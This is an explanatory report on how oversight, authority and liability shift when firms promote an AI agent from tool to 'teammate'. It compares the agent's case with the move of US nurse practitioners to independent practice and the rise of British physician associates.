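# What changes in oversight when an AI tool is promoted to teammate

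## Supervision, scope and the move from tool to teammate

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over several steps, such as editing files or sending messages, rather than only returning text. Companies first used AI in office work mostly as a tool that employees consulted. Many now give agents a name, a standing role and some authority to act. These companies have to work out how to supervise a subordinate whose job has just grown, as hospitals, airlines and law firms did long before them.

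An agent that handles invoices might start as a tool that an accounts clerk opens when she needs it. She gives it an invoice and the matching purchase order and asks for a short memo on any discrepancies. She reads the memo, corrects it and sends it to her manager under her own name. If the memo leaves out a price mismatch, the mistake is hers.

Some months later, the firm gives the same agent a job title, monthly performance reviews and responsibility for invoice intake on the finance team's workflow chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes this later arrangement at an imagined mid-sized firm, which calls its agent Heath Ledger. The agent now starts work when an invoice arrives, without anyone prompting it. It extracts the vendor, amount and due date, looks for the purchase order, and assembles a packet with a summary and a recommendation to approve,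 reject or hold. It can also route the packet to the budget owner, ask the submitter for a missing document, or schedule the invoice for the next payment run, all without a human. It cannot release money, and a manager still signs off before any payment goes out.

The software may be the same before and after the promotion. As Wiles and colleagues point out, an "AI employee" is often the same technology that people elsewhere operate by hand. But the firm has changed the work around it. The clerk used to check each memo before it reached the manager, who now receives a packet that nobody has checked. Her job description is the same, but she now has to do the clerk's checking as well as her own work.

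A *tool* is a system that performs a bounded task when a person asks, and that person owns the result. A *teammate*, or AI employee, is an AI agent with a standing role, its own access and some authority to act without being asked each time. *Promotion* means expanding what a role may do without prior approval. A role's *scope of practice*, a term from the health professions, is the set of tasks the role may perform and the conditions on them. Heath Ledger's scope includes scheduling payments but not releasing them.

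An AI tool's title may not match its authority. A firm can list a chatbot on its organisational chart without letting it do anything new, or it can remove an approval step without telling anyone. Chart listings are easier to count than unannounced promotions. Of the 1,261 managers whom Wiles and colleagues surveyed, 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on an organisational chart.

### A disputed word

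Researchers do not agree on what makes an AI system a teammate. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, reviewed 53 papers reporting experiments on "human-AI teams" and sorted them by how the members depended on one another, who led and how they communicated. In the largest group, 18 studies, one person and one AI system worked in turn. Typically, the system suggests a label for a photograph of a dog, and the person then decides on the breed. The person could do the whole task alone and always makes the final decision, and Hughes and Habli find it hard to say how such a system is more than a tool. In another group of four studies, mostly using video games, the human and the AI system had the same role and shared the lead. A definition that required a real teammate with capabilities of its own would, by their count, exclude 25 studies, or 46% of the total.

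A finding about shared leadership in a football video game is weak evidence about a manager who approves payments. Little of the experimental work involves anything like Heath Ledger. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier studies for relying on single-user chatbots, game bots or humans pretending to be machines, often with strangers who met only for the experiment. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence* (2026) proposes reading this literature by starting with the human arrangement: who acts, who has authority and who sees the system's output.

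Experts and people at work also understand the word "teammate" differently. In *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a committee of the US National Academies took the view that the word implies neither a humanlike system nor any loss of human control. The committee observed that human-animal pairs make good teams, and that who controls whom is a separate matter from who is on the team. For *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) interviewed 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies, who were more wary. They readily accepted language models as tools, because a named human clearly owned the result, but hesitated when a model began to look like a collaborator, because they could no longer tell who would be responsible for an error. They did value such collaboration for brainstorming, where a person would still make the final judgment. One engineer said the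 breakthrough on a stalled project came from "making the role clearer" rather than from improving the model.

This report follows the committee in using "teammate" to describe a role, with no implication of personhood, because that usage seems better for analysis. But the interviews suggest that the label can blur responsibility even where the formal rules are clear. The consultants Ferrazzi and Smith (2026) defend the term in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, but concede that it does not settle how much authority a company should grant an AI or how closely to supervise it.

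### From checking everything to checking nothing

Supervision comes in degrees. Under prior review, someone checks every decision before it takes effect, as the manager does with Heath Ledger's payments. Under retrospective review, someone checks every decision afterwards, which catches errors only after they have happened. Sampled review checks a fraction of decisions, which gives a fair estimate of how often things go wrong but misses most individual mistakes. The least supervised arrangement is independence, where nobody checks routinely and problems surface through complaints, audits or accidents.

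How much supervision a task needs depends a good deal on whether the action can be undone. If Heath Ledger asks a supplier for a document the firm already has, the firm can apologise, so checking a sample of requests each week is enough. Payments need closer supervision because money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered.

Medical training has worked out this gradient in more detail than most fields. It uses *entrustable professional activities*, which are specific clinical tasks, such as a lumbar puncture in a child, that a supervisor can decide to hand over. Olle ten Cate's *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016) explains that supervisors ask whether they can trust a particular trainee to do a particular activity without supervision, and if not, why not, rather than grading the trainee's general competence.

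Chen, van den Broek and ten Cate published a five-level scale of supervision for students in 2015. At level 1, the supervisor does not trust the student to perform the activity at all. Level 2 allows it with the supervisor in the room. At level 3, the supervisor may be elsewhere but double-checks every finding. Level 4 still involves indirect supervision, and at level 5 the student works unsupervised. *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students’ Clinical Skills Performance* describes how one clerkship used the scale for 13 activities. Before choosing a level, the supervising clinicians had to state whether they had directly observed the student with patients and whether they felt comfortable making the decision at all. They then chose the level for the student's *next* patient encounter, so the rating was a forecast.

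Trust of this kind does not automatically carry over from one activity to another, so a single verdict of "ready" can hide differences between them. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities*, 98% of graduating residents (doctors finishing specialty training) had reached unsupervised practice in newborn care, but only 53% had in behavioural and mental health.

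Ten Cate also argues that entrustment combines an assessment of ability with a *right* to act, and that the supervisor who grants this right accepts a risk to patients. The supervisor therefore needs to look beyond ability to integrity, reliability and humility, which is roughly a readiness to recognise one's limits and ask for help. An AI agent's score on a test of invoice processing is evidence of ability, but it is not yet a reason to let the agent schedule payments, and it is little evidence of whether the agent will flag an invoice it cannot make sense of.

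Several medical educators want to extend the scheme to software. Gin, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, propose an entrustment scale for AI tools in health professions education. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* contains a similar proposal, in which the same system might be suitable for explaining a concept in a new way but not for deciding whether a student progresses. Office workers seem to arrive at the same idea unprompted, since users whom Qadri and colleagues interviewed felt that an agent should earn its autonomy step by step.

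The analogy is weak in one respect. A supervisor who watched a resident last month can assume that the same person will turn up tomorrow. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that an agent's behaviour can shift when its maker updates the model, when someone edits its instructions, or when it gains new tools or accumulates memory, sometimes without its users noticing. A decision in March to trust an agent with a task may concern a system that no longer exists in June. It would make sense to tie each promotion to a particular version and configuration, and to repeat at least part of the assessment after a change.

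The other difficulty for oversight is the volume of work. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, use the example of an agent that handles dozens of items of a researcher's correspondence an hour. If she approves each reply, she still has to go through all her correspondence, with an extra step added. If she only looks at overall patterns, she learns of a breach of confidence after it has happened. They propose doing much of the supervision earlier. Before the agent starts, the person in charge sets rules, limits and values, along with the conditions under which it must stop and hand over, then revises them after inspecting what it did. This is similar to how a profession defines a scope of practice. Someone still has to review whether the agent kept to the rules and whether the rules were any good.

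### Formal and real authority

Heath Ledger's manager approves every payment, which on paper is the strictest form of supervision. Whether it is strict in practice depends on who has real authority over the payments. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A superior who knows less than her subordinate about a choice will often do best to accept the recommendation, and then the subordinate has in effect decided.

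Suppose 200 packets arrive in a day and the manager has time to open the original invoice for 20 of them. She can form her own view of those 20. For the other 180, she has only the agent's summary and recommendation, and no basis for disagreeing with them. She signs all 200 packets but makes her own decision on at most 20. If the volume rises to 1,000, her formal authority stays the same, but the share she can decide for herself falls from a tenth to a fiftieth.

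Overload, urgency and lenient rules are among the conditions that Aghion and Tirole connect with a subordinate's real authority. All three are likely when a firm deploys an agent to process more invoices, faster, with fewer people. It also matters which 20 invoices the manager opens. If she opens the ones the agent has marked as doubtful, she is still relying on its judgment about where to look. A random selection would give her some information the agent has not filtered.

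None of this shows that she should take back all the control. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, a subordinate with more real authority shows more initiative, but the principal loses some control. The theory has to be applied with some care when the subordinate is software. Baum and colleagues note that economists usually assume an agent with its own interests, whom the principal can steer with incentives, and that this assumption does not carry over to an AI agent, whose dispositions may differ from what the principal intended. The part of the theory about information still applies.

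The commentary behind Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* is about hospitals, but it offers a usable account of what the manager would need to keep real authority. In it, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen say that a clinician must know how the system works, have enough time to examine what it produces, be entitled to disagree with it, and be able in practice to step in. Heath Ledger's manager has the authority and can withhold a signature, but she lacks the time and probably the knowledge.

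### Employers, makers and blame

Accountability means having to explain a result and bear its consequences. Legal liability is one form of accountability. Its rules differ between countries, but two old ideas recur.

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer took every care. The usual justification is that the employer directs the work, profits from it and can generally pay. The injured person can often sue the employee too, and the employer can retrain or dismiss the employee. An employer may also be at fault for its own carelessness, such as hiring someone unfit or failing to supervise.

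A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect in its product. The defect may be a flaw in one item, an unsafe design or a missing warning. In many legal systems, the injured person must prove the defect and the harm but not that the manufacturer was careless. Product liability mostly covers injury and damaged property, so a firm whose software misdirects a payment would more likely rely on its contract with the vendor.

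Heath Ledger does not fit these ideas neatly. The chart lists it as an employee, but the law does not treat it as a person who can owe damages, and a bad performance review has no consequences for it. The vendor may respond to any complaint by saying that the firm chose the settings and granted the access. The firm still has to answer for its decision to deploy the agent and for its supervision. Baum and colleagues defend a moral counterpart to this position, arguing that whoever sets the agent's terms must answer for what it does, even when not at fault, because that person could have taken precautions beforehand.

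### Automation bias and the three questions

A manager with enough time and full authority might still not check. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. If Heath Ledger recommends paying a duplicate invoice and the manager agrees because the packet looks complete, she has followed bad advice. She can also go wrong by taking the absence of a warning as proof that all is well. This second error is harder to guard against because the screen shows nothing for her to question. Long stretches of correct output make the problem worse because, as Baum and colleagues put it, attention drifts and anomalies become familiar.

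*Deference* is a broader term that means accepting another's judgment without checking it independently. It can be reasonable, as when a doctor relies on a laboratory's blood count, but it becomes a problem when an organisation counts the person who defers as a safeguard.

The same three questions apply to each of the professions and AI deployments that follow.

The clerk answered for mistakes made with the invoice tool. After the tool is promoted to teammate, the manager formally answers for them, despite not doing the work and seeing little of it.

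A *challenge right* is a recognised power, sometimes a duty, to question or stop another's decision without penalty. The manager can refuse a payment. It is less clear whether the clerk, who is no longer assigned to the case, may halt an invoice that Heath Ledger has scheduled, or whether the agent may delay a payment that the manager wants to rush.

Neither the org chart nor the approval rate shows who defers to whom in practice. A manager who approves 99% of an agent's packets may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading them. Adding a few packets with known errors to her queue and counting how many she sends back would help distinguish the two.

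## Nurse practitioners and the move to independent practice

A nurse practitioner is a registered nurse with further training, usually a master's degree, who examines patients, diagnoses illnesses and prescribes treatment. Doctors once did nearly all of this work. Over the past sixty years, American states have let nurse practitioners do more and more of it without a doctor's approval. Because the states changed their rules at different times and on different terms, researchers can compare states that kept supervision with states that dropped it.

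The physician Henry Silver and the nurse Loretta Ford developed the nurse practitioner role in Colorado in 1965 (Mundinger, 1994). Children in the state's rural and remote areas were in poor health, and *Advanced practice nursing* describes how the new training prepared nurses to diagnose and prescribe for them and their families. Conditions elsewhere also favoured the role. According to *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022), doctors were specialising, access to care was getting worse, and the new federal insurance programmes, Medicare and Medicaid, brought money for training.

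The role then grew in small steps. A state might let practitioners prescribe more classes of drugs one year and, years later, let them sign death certificates or refer patients without a doctor's approval. *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States* (Fitzpatrick, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) notes that many states added privileges like these for years before they removed physician oversight altogether.

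Since 1998, Medicare has paid nurse practitioners directly in all settings, at 85% of the physician's rate. But it still covers only services they perform in collaboration with a physician, even in states that no longer require that collaboration.

Estimates of the number of nurse practitioners in the US vary widely. *Data Sources and Methods for Counting Nurse Practitioners (NPs) in the U.S* (2025), from the American Association of Nurse Practitioners, gives 461,246 with active licences in 2025, up from 325,242 in 2020. The federal Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated only 307,390 for 2024, because it counts employees in patient care and leaves out practice owners, the self-employed and those who mainly teach. *Total Number of Nurse Practitioners* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, gives 375,650.

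### Three legal regimes

AANP sorts the states into three groups. Under *full practice*, all nurse practitioners may diagnose, treat and prescribe under the sole authority of the state's nursing board. Under *reduced practice*, they usually need a collaborative agreement with another health provider for their whole career. Under *restricted practice*, they need career-long supervision, delegation or team management by another provider. In *Nurse practitioner scope of practice by state* (2026), the trade publisher Becker's lists 27 states and Washington, D.C. under full practice, 12 under reduced and 11 under restricted. *Barriers to Practice and the Impact on Health Care* counts 22 states and Washington, D.C. under full practice in 2017.

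Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, compared one state from each group as a basis for designing a similar scheme for medical AI. To illustrate the comparison, suppose a nurse practitioner wants to add a second drug for a man whose blood pressure stays high.

In Massachusetts, the full practice example, a nurse practitioner may work in the clinical areas where she holds a current certification. If this case falls in one of them, she can prescribe the drug without telling a physician. The nursing board still oversees her, and even full practice states limit some higher-risk activities.

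In Arkansas, a reduced-practice state, a nurse practitioner needs a collaborative agreement with a physician. She can prescribe a drug if the agreement covers it. She has to keep the agreement on site and produce it if the nursing board asks.

In Florida, the example of a restricted state, a nurse practitioner needs a supervisory protocol with at least one physician and may perform only the functions in it. The physician must maintain supervision "for directing the specific course of medical treatment". If she prescribes a drug the protocol does not cover, she has gone beyond her licence, and the state can discipline her.

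Nurse practitioners and physicians have different working relationships in Arkansas and Florida, although the documents may look alike. In reduced practice states such as Arkansas, the two work on equal or nearly equal terms. In restricted practice states such as Florida, the practitioner is the physician's subordinate, and the physician delegates to her the authority to treat and prescribe.

Real state law is messier than this. Morrell and colleagues left out the parts of the Massachusetts and Florida rules that did not fit the categories. Massachusetts requires new practitioners to hold an agreement for a set period before they can work without one. Florida lets some practitioners work autonomously, though only in primary care, and Livanos (2026), in *APRN Legislative Updates*, describes a bill to remove that limit. (Livanos directs government affairs for the national council of nursing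 boards.)

### Earning independence by the hour

Wisconsin was on the reduced practice list until it changed its law in September 2026. *Wisconsin lets APRNs practice without physicians* (Reynolds, 2026) sets out the terms. A nurse must first work 3,840 hours as a registered nurse, then another 3,840 hours in the advanced role with a physician or dentist immediately available for consultation. Each stage must last at least 24 months. She can then apply to the nursing board for independence, and she may face discipline if she practises alone without its approval.

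These rules require time served, but nobody has to watch a nurse practitioner treat a patient and judge whether she is ready, as supervisors do in medical training schemes that use entrustment. The amount of time also varies widely between states. *Mapping Nurse Practitioners' Scope of Practice Laws* found that ten states had transition periods in 2019, ranging from 1,040 hours to five years. New Jersey's new law requires 5,000 hours. A bill in Utah would have required 6,000 hours of nursing experience for a practitioner's licence, but legislators cut the figure to 2,000 and then dropped it.

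The required periods of supervision differ so much that they look like the product of bargaining. Wisconsin's governor vetoed earlier versions of the law in 2022 and 2024 and signed one with longer supervision and limits on pain treatment, after which the state's medical society went from opposed to neutral. AANP's *Full Practice Authority and Time-in-Practice Requirements* (2025) calls such periods political compromises with no evidence behind them. That may be too strong, because Chan and Chen found suggestive evidence that some differences between nurse practitioners and physicians in emergency departments shrink among clinicians who have seen more patients. But they measured experience, which a nurse can gain with or without a signed agreement.

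### What a collaborative agreement contains

The nurse practitioner and the physician write the agreement together. It specifies which activities the practitioner may carry out, which drugs she may prescribe and how much oversight the physician will provide. States often require the agreement to cover certain topics, such as how the physician will review her prescribing, and may forbid others. According to Morrell and colleagues, Arkansas does not allow these agreements to cover controlled substances. The practitioner and the physician generally decide the rest.

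This freedom lets them fit the agreement to her skills and the practice's needs. A physician might read all the charts of a newly qualified practitioner and one in twenty of a colleague of ten years. It also means that two practitioners under the same state law can have very different amounts of supervision.

If an agreement between a physician and a nurse practitioner leads to complaints in Arkansas, the state medical board can review the role of either or both. It considers whether either is unable to manage their responsibilities under the agreement without harming the quality of care. A complaint about a prescription can therefore lead to an inquiry into the physician's supervision. Where there is no agreement, there is only the practitioner's conduct to examine.

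### Evidence from primary care

The first well-known trial took place in the practice of two family doctors in Burlington, Ontario. Spitzer, Sackett and colleagues (1974) compared patients who received conventional care from the doctors with patients who received care mainly from nurse practitioners. Deaths were similar in the two groups, and the researchers found no differences in physical, social or emotional functioning. The quality of care also seemed similar, judged by how the clinicians handled a set of indicator conditions. Patients and staff were highly satisfied. The arrangement saved society money but was not profitable for the doctors, because reimbursement for the nurses' services was restricted.

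Mary Mundinger, then dean of nursing at Columbia University, and her colleagues published a larger trial in 2000. They randomly assigned 1,316 patients in New York, most of them Hispanic and none with a regular source of care, to 7 nurse practitioners or 17 physicians. Medical Economics reported that the nurse practitioners practiced independently, could prescribe drugs, had hospital privileges, and had to meet the same productivity requirements as the doctors. After six months, the researchers found no significant difference in health between the two groups of patients. Mundinger said this suggested that the two professions were interchangeable in such work. One doctor the magazine consulted called the results "far from convincing".

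In a much larger study, Johnny Huynh, David Studdert and two colleagues examined prescriptions for Medicare patients aged 65 and over in 29 states from 2013 to 2019. They counted drugs that the American Geriatrics Society's Beers Criteria list as inappropriate for older people. HealthDay (2023) reports that the 23,669 nurse practitioners wrote 1.63 inappropriate prescriptions per hundred and the 50,060 primary care physicians wrote 1.69, and that the gap almost vanished after adjustment.

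Stanford Health Policy's *Nurse Practitioners Prescribing Medication for Older Patients* reports that nurse practitioners were overrepresented among both the best and the worst prescribers, which the averages hide. Rates also varied much more between states than between nurse practitioners and physicians. Requiring a physician to supervise every nurse practitioner spends effort on the best prescribers and leaves the worst physicians unchecked. Checking each clinician's record would find more of the poor prescribing, and the researchers recommended doing so regardless of profession.

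Other researchers compare state laws instead of clinicians. Yang and colleagues (2020) reviewed these studies in *State Nurse Practitioner Practice Regulations and U.S. Health Care Delivery Outcomes* and concluded that full practice laws increase access to and use of care, especially for rural and underserved people, without lowering quality.

More recent work gives weaker support to the claim about access. Fitzpatrick and colleagues studied Connecticut, Maryland and Minnesota, which had each made one abrupt change with no other major reform around the same time. In the simplest model, primary care visits to nurse practitioners rose slightly after the change. Once the researchers controlled for local conditions such as income and population, the rise was about 1%, which could be due to chance. Total emergency department visits did not differ significantly. The article's summary overstates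 these results by presenting full practice as a boost to access and outcomes.

### The emergency department study

The least favourable evidence comes from veterans' hospitals. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration let its nurse practitioners work without physician supervision, regardless of state law. Chan and Chen studied 1.1 million visits to 44 of its emergency departments between January 2017 and January 2020.

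Nurse practitioners saw healthier patients than physicians did, and the comparison had to account for this. In the raw figures, nurse practitioners appear to do better. Their patients stayed 120 minutes on average and cost $813, compared with 175 minutes and $978 for physicians' patients. Within 30 days, 0.8% had a preventable hospitalisation, compared with 1.4% of physicians' patients.

To get round this, Chan and Chen used the staff rota. The number of nurse practitioners on duty varies from day to day, and patients do not know it when they fall ill. Someone who arrives when two practitioners are working is more likely to see one than someone who arrives at the same department at a similar time when none is. The two groups of patients should be much the same, so the researchers could compare them to estimate what difference the clinician made.

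Later results were less favourable to nurse practitioners. Chan and Chen found that seeing one lengthened a patient's stay by 11%, raised the cost of the visit by 7%, and increased preventable hospitalisations within 30 days by 20% relative to the average. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths. They estimated that sending a quarter of patients to nurse practitioners would cost the system a net $129 million a year compared with using none, even though nurse practitioners earn about half as much as physicians.

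They also found more variation within each profession than between the two. In 38% of random pairings of a nurse practitioner with a physician, the nurse practitioner was more productive. The spending gap between a fairly good and a fairly poor clinician in the same profession was about three times the average gap between the professions. Yet the departments gave harder cases to physicians as a group, and hardly matched them to better clinicians within each profession.

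### Why the results differ

The setting is part of the answer. In primary care, many visits concern familiar conditions, and a clinician who is unsure can order a test and see the patient again next week. Emergency patients tend to be sicker, and the decisions harder to postpone. In Chan and Chen's data, the gap was smaller for patients with fewer other illnesses, which fits this explanation. Using nurse practitioners for the least complex quarter of cases added about a fifth as much net spending as using them for a quarter of cases of average complexity.

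Simply comparing the two professions' patients also makes nurse practitioners look better than they are wherever they get the easier cases, and the veterans' data show how large this selection effect can be. The randomised trials avoid this problem, but they were small. According to an earlier systematic review quoted by Chan and Chen, only one of the studies it covered was large enough to establish that care was equivalent.

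A study also has to measure an outcome that could reveal a difference. About 1% of the veterans had a preventable hospitalisation, so an increase of a fifth means roughly two more per thousand patients. Among the 806 patients in the nurse practitioner group of Mundinger's trial, an effect of that size would have sent perhaps two more to hospital, too few to distinguish from chance. Satisfaction and general health after six months are worth knowing about, but they could easily stay the same while a rare harm became more common.

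None of these comparisons isolates the effect of supervision. Chan and Chen compared unsupervised nurse practitioners with physicians, so their study does not show whether a supervising physician would have prevented the additional hospitalisations. They mention a study by Currie and Zhang of primary care in the same veterans' system, in which nurse practitioners and physician assistants, most of them supervised, did not seem to perform worse than physicians. Supervision might explain the different result, but the patients and the kind of work were different too.

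The closest thing to a direct test came during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many states suspended their requirements for agreements. Livanos describes a review of disciplinary records in 27 states that found no rise in cases against advanced practice nurses. This is useful evidence that independence did not lead to a wave of serious misconduct. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary quality, because a board usually hears about a case only when someone complains, and a patient who gets a slightly worse drug is unlikely to know.

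### The dispute over independence

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of American doctors, has campaigned for years against what it calls "scope creep", partly on the grounds that nurse practitioners have less training. Physicians complete four years of medical school and at least three of residency, while nurse practitioners may finish a master's degree in one or two years and need no residency. The AMA also relies on the emergency department study. *Author of landmark study on NPs in ED*, written by Smith for the association, presents the study as clear proof that care by nurse practitioners costs more and is of lower quality, and contrasts that care with care from physician-led teams.

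Chan is more cautious in the same article. He calls a professional title a "coarse signal" of productivity and says the findings might not apply to primary care. He wants research on whether supervision or collaboration narrows the gap, and on what happens to waiting times. Both questions bear directly on the AMA's argument. If supervision does little, the study supports sending difficult emergencies to physicians but not requiring agreements in a rural clinic. Waiting times matter because for some patients the alternative to a nurse practitioner is a long wait.

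The Emergency Nurses Association responded in 2022 that it had concerns about the study's methods and that the debate should be about strengthening teamwork during a staffing crisis, according to *Organizations Take Issue with Data Regarding Nurse Practitioner Care in the ED*. Others point to the broader literature. *A global perspective of advanced practice nursing research* pooled earlier systematic reviews from many countries. Nineteen of the reviews covered patient safety, and none of the studies favoured the control groups. Livanos goes further and treats the disciplinary records as evidence that the restrictions are unrelated to safety.

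The nursing side has the stronger case on routine primary care, where several kinds of study agree. On emergency care, the rota method is stronger than any method used in the older trials, and general complaints about methodology are not enough to dismiss its results. Both sides tend to argue about the profession as a whole, but the best evidence suggests that the type of patient and the individual clinician matter more.

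### Who is liable

A supervising physician who employs a nurse practitioner can be vicariously liable for her mistakes. A physician who doesn't employ her can still be liable for careless supervision, such as failing to do the chart reviews promised in their agreement, which gives a cautious physician some reason to promise little in writing. Courts tend to look at how much control the physician had over the treatment, so a signature on an agreement does not settle the matter by itself.

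Nurse practitioners remain responsible for the care they give under supervision. Florida, where many still work under a protocol, requires proof of malpractice insurance or an exemption before it grants a licence, according to Practical Law's *Non-Physician Practitioners* (2026). An injured patient may have claims against both the practitioner and the physician. Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against supervision agreements, acknowledges in *Restrictions to Care* that supporters value them partly as a way to manage liability.

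When supervision ends, the physician is no longer liable for the nurse practitioner's work, but the practitioner still is. Wisconsin requires independent practitioners to carry malpractice insurance and pay into a state fund that compensates injured patients. A hospital or clinic that employs a practitioner remains vicariously liable.

Benjamin McMichael, Barbara Safriet and Peter Buerhaus found in 2018 that physicians made fewer malpractice payments after states relaxed their rules on nurse practitioners. This fits the idea that supervision had exposed doctors to claims over other people's decisions. Some of those claims may have moved to the nurse practitioners, so the drop does not show that fewer patients were harmed.

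Some legislators want to tie responsibility more tightly to physicians. A Missouri bill from 2026 would let other professionals do work that counts as medicine only if a physician stays actively involved with each patient and remains "the primary and responsible party" for diagnosis and treatment. Physicians would have to answer for every patient a practitioner saw, and unless they got time to see those patients, they would be answering for someone else's decisions. The bill had not received a hearing when Livanos described it.

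### Supervision or a signature

Some nurse practitioners pay a physician a monthly fee to sign the required supervision agreement, and the physician may never meet their patients. Critics say supervision often amounts to little more than this. It is hard to establish how often, because the agreements record only what the physician promised to do.

*Views and experiences of nurse practitioners and medical practitioners with collaborative practice* reviews research in which some doctors understood supervision as giving consultations, or as just being available on site. Wisconsin law similarly requires a physician who is "immediately available". Under that arrangement, the nurse practitioner decides when to ask, so the physician hears only about cases the practitioner already finds difficult and won't catch mistakes the practitioner makes with confidence.

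Chan and Chen's data offer a rough check on whether having a physician available helps. The veterans' emergency departments must always have a physician on duty. Nurse practitioners there asked for more formal consultations than physicians did and ordered more scans and X-rays, but their patients did not do measurably better when the physicians on duty were better. The nurse practitioners did not have to consult those physicians, so the result may not apply where consultation is required.

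New Jersey's experience also suggests that some agreements were a formality. The state suspended the requirement in 2020 and did not bring it back until April 2026. Nurse practitioners had by then worked for almost six years without having to hold an agreement. When the outgoing governor gave them 30 days to find a physician, his successor extended the deadline, for fear that patients would lose care while practitioners searched for someone to sign. For those practitioners, the agreement was something to obtain before they could carry on with the same work. New Jersey then created a path to independence for experienced practitioners in primary and behavioural care. (A similar role in Britain, the physician associate, has gone the other way.)

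On the other side, many agreements survive where the law does not require them. In full practice states with no transition period, 32.3% of the nurse practitioners in AANP's surveys still had one. When AANP asked why in 2024, 80.3% of those in such states said their employer required it, and only 8.5% mentioned state law. Employers may keep agreements because they have found that they improve care, because of insurers, or because nobody has revised the hospital's rules. The survey cannot distinguish these reasons, but it shows that a change in the law is only one part of a promotion. In Wisconsin, too, employers may go on requiring agreements, and lawyers have advised practices to revise theirs rather than end them until Medicare's position is clear.

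A physician who reviews only a nurse practitioner's charts is in much the same position as the manager who approves Heath Ledger's invoices. The practitioner examined the patient and wrote the notes, so any symptom she missed will be missing from the chart. To supervise her properly, the physician would have to see some of the patients.

### Disagreeing with the physician

Suppose the physician hears about the second blood pressure drug and thinks it too risky for the patient's kidneys. In a full practice state, the physician's objection is advice from a colleague. The nurse practitioner can follow it or go ahead with the drug, and she is responsible for the result. If the physician believes she is dangerous, he or she can go to her employer or the nursing board.

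In a reduced practice state, the nurse practitioner can also go ahead, provided the agreement covers the drug. But although the law may describe the two as near equals, the physician can usually withdraw from the agreement, and she then cannot treat patients until she finds another physician to sign. The physician loses much less if the agreement ends, so she has more reason to give way when they disagree, especially in a rural area where there are few doctors to ask.

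Under restricted practice, the physician directs the treatment and has the final say in a disagreement. The nurse practitioner can object, and because she holds her own licence, she can refuse an order she thinks will harm the patient, but she cannot give the treatment she prefers instead.

The rules that Morrell and colleagues compare all concern what a nurse practitioner may do and who oversees her. None gives her a recognised power to stop a physician's decision, even in states that treat her as fully competent to make the same decision herself. If she sees a doctor prescribe a dangerous drug combination, she has to rely on any nurse's ordinary duty to speak up and on the doctor's willingness to listen.

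The two professions also disagree about what independence means. In the research on collaborative practice, nurse practitioners described autonomy as taking full responsibility for a patient and consulting a doctor when necessary. Doctors considered a nurse practitioner autonomous when she did not need to consult them. By the doctors' definition, every question she asks is a sign that she is not ready, which gives her a reason to keep her doubts to herself. Family doctors who worked with a nurse practitioner were more willing than others to let nurse practitioners do most tasks unsupervised. Seeing the work may have persuaded them, or they may have favored the idea already.

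## Physician associates in Britain, a role widened and then narrowed

Physician associates work under a doctor's supervision in British hospitals and general practices. They take histories and examine patients, and many have also diagnosed and treated them. They have not been to medical school, and most have a science degree followed by a two-year course. Anaesthesia associates, a much smaller group, help to give anaesthetics, usually with one consultant (a senior specialist) supervising two of them. Neither group may prescribe drugs or order X-rays.

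Local managers with shifts to fill gave British physician associates much of their scope of practice, and the government has since agreed to remove some of it. In the United States, state legislatures gave nurse practitioners the right to practise independently, often after years of argument over the terms.

### Growth before rules

The National Health Service (NHS) borrowed the physician associate role from the American physician assistant, mainly to ease a shortage of doctors. The first physician associates started work in 2002 and the first anaesthesia associates in 2004, according to *The Leng review* (Leng, 2025), the report of a government-commissioned inquiry. Both were called "assistants" at first, and physician assistants became "associates" in 2014.

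In June 2015, the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced that 1,000 physician associates would join general practice in England, which then employed fewer than 20. A national scheme that funds extra staff for general practices later began to cover them. By June 2024, general practice had the equivalent of more than 2,000 full-time associates. The number in hospitals rose from about 100 in 2015 to more than 1,600 in March 2025. The NHS workforce plan of 2023 aimed for 10,000 physician associates by 2037, along with 2,000 anaesthesia associates. England had only 120 anaesthesia associates in 2025.

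Regulation took much longer. The High Court judge Lambert (2025) recounts that a government consultation in 2017 rated the risk from physician associates as high because of their wide scope, workplaces and level of supervision. The consultation also noted that some anaesthesia associates were working beyond their agreed scope with limited supervision. In 2019 the government chose the General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, to regulate associates too. The GMC began regulating them on 13 December 2024, six months after the number of associates in general practice peaked. Until then, associates had only a voluntary register.

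Associates could move between specialties without further formal training, so they were useful to any service that was short of doctors. Leng found that some services had used them to fill gaps in the medical rota without considering how much less training they had, on the understanding that doctors would supervise them. But the doctors do not appear to have received training in supervision or time to do it. A manager could see each of these decisions as covering a shift, but together they gave associates a larger role across the country that nobody had planned.

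### Responsible for patients they had not seen

In 2023 the health minister Will Quince told the House of Commons that physician associates are responsible for their own actions and decisions, while the supervising consultant or GP ultimately retains responsibility for the patient (Hansard, 2023). This division is reasonable if the supervisor knows what the associate is doing.

Prescribing shows how supervision could go wrong. Associates cannot prescribe, so a doctor has to sign for any drug they recommend. Resident doctors, who are qualified but still training in a specialty, told Leng they found it difficult to sign for patients they had not assessed. A resident has only the associate's account unless she examines the patient herself, which uses up the time the associate was supposed to save.

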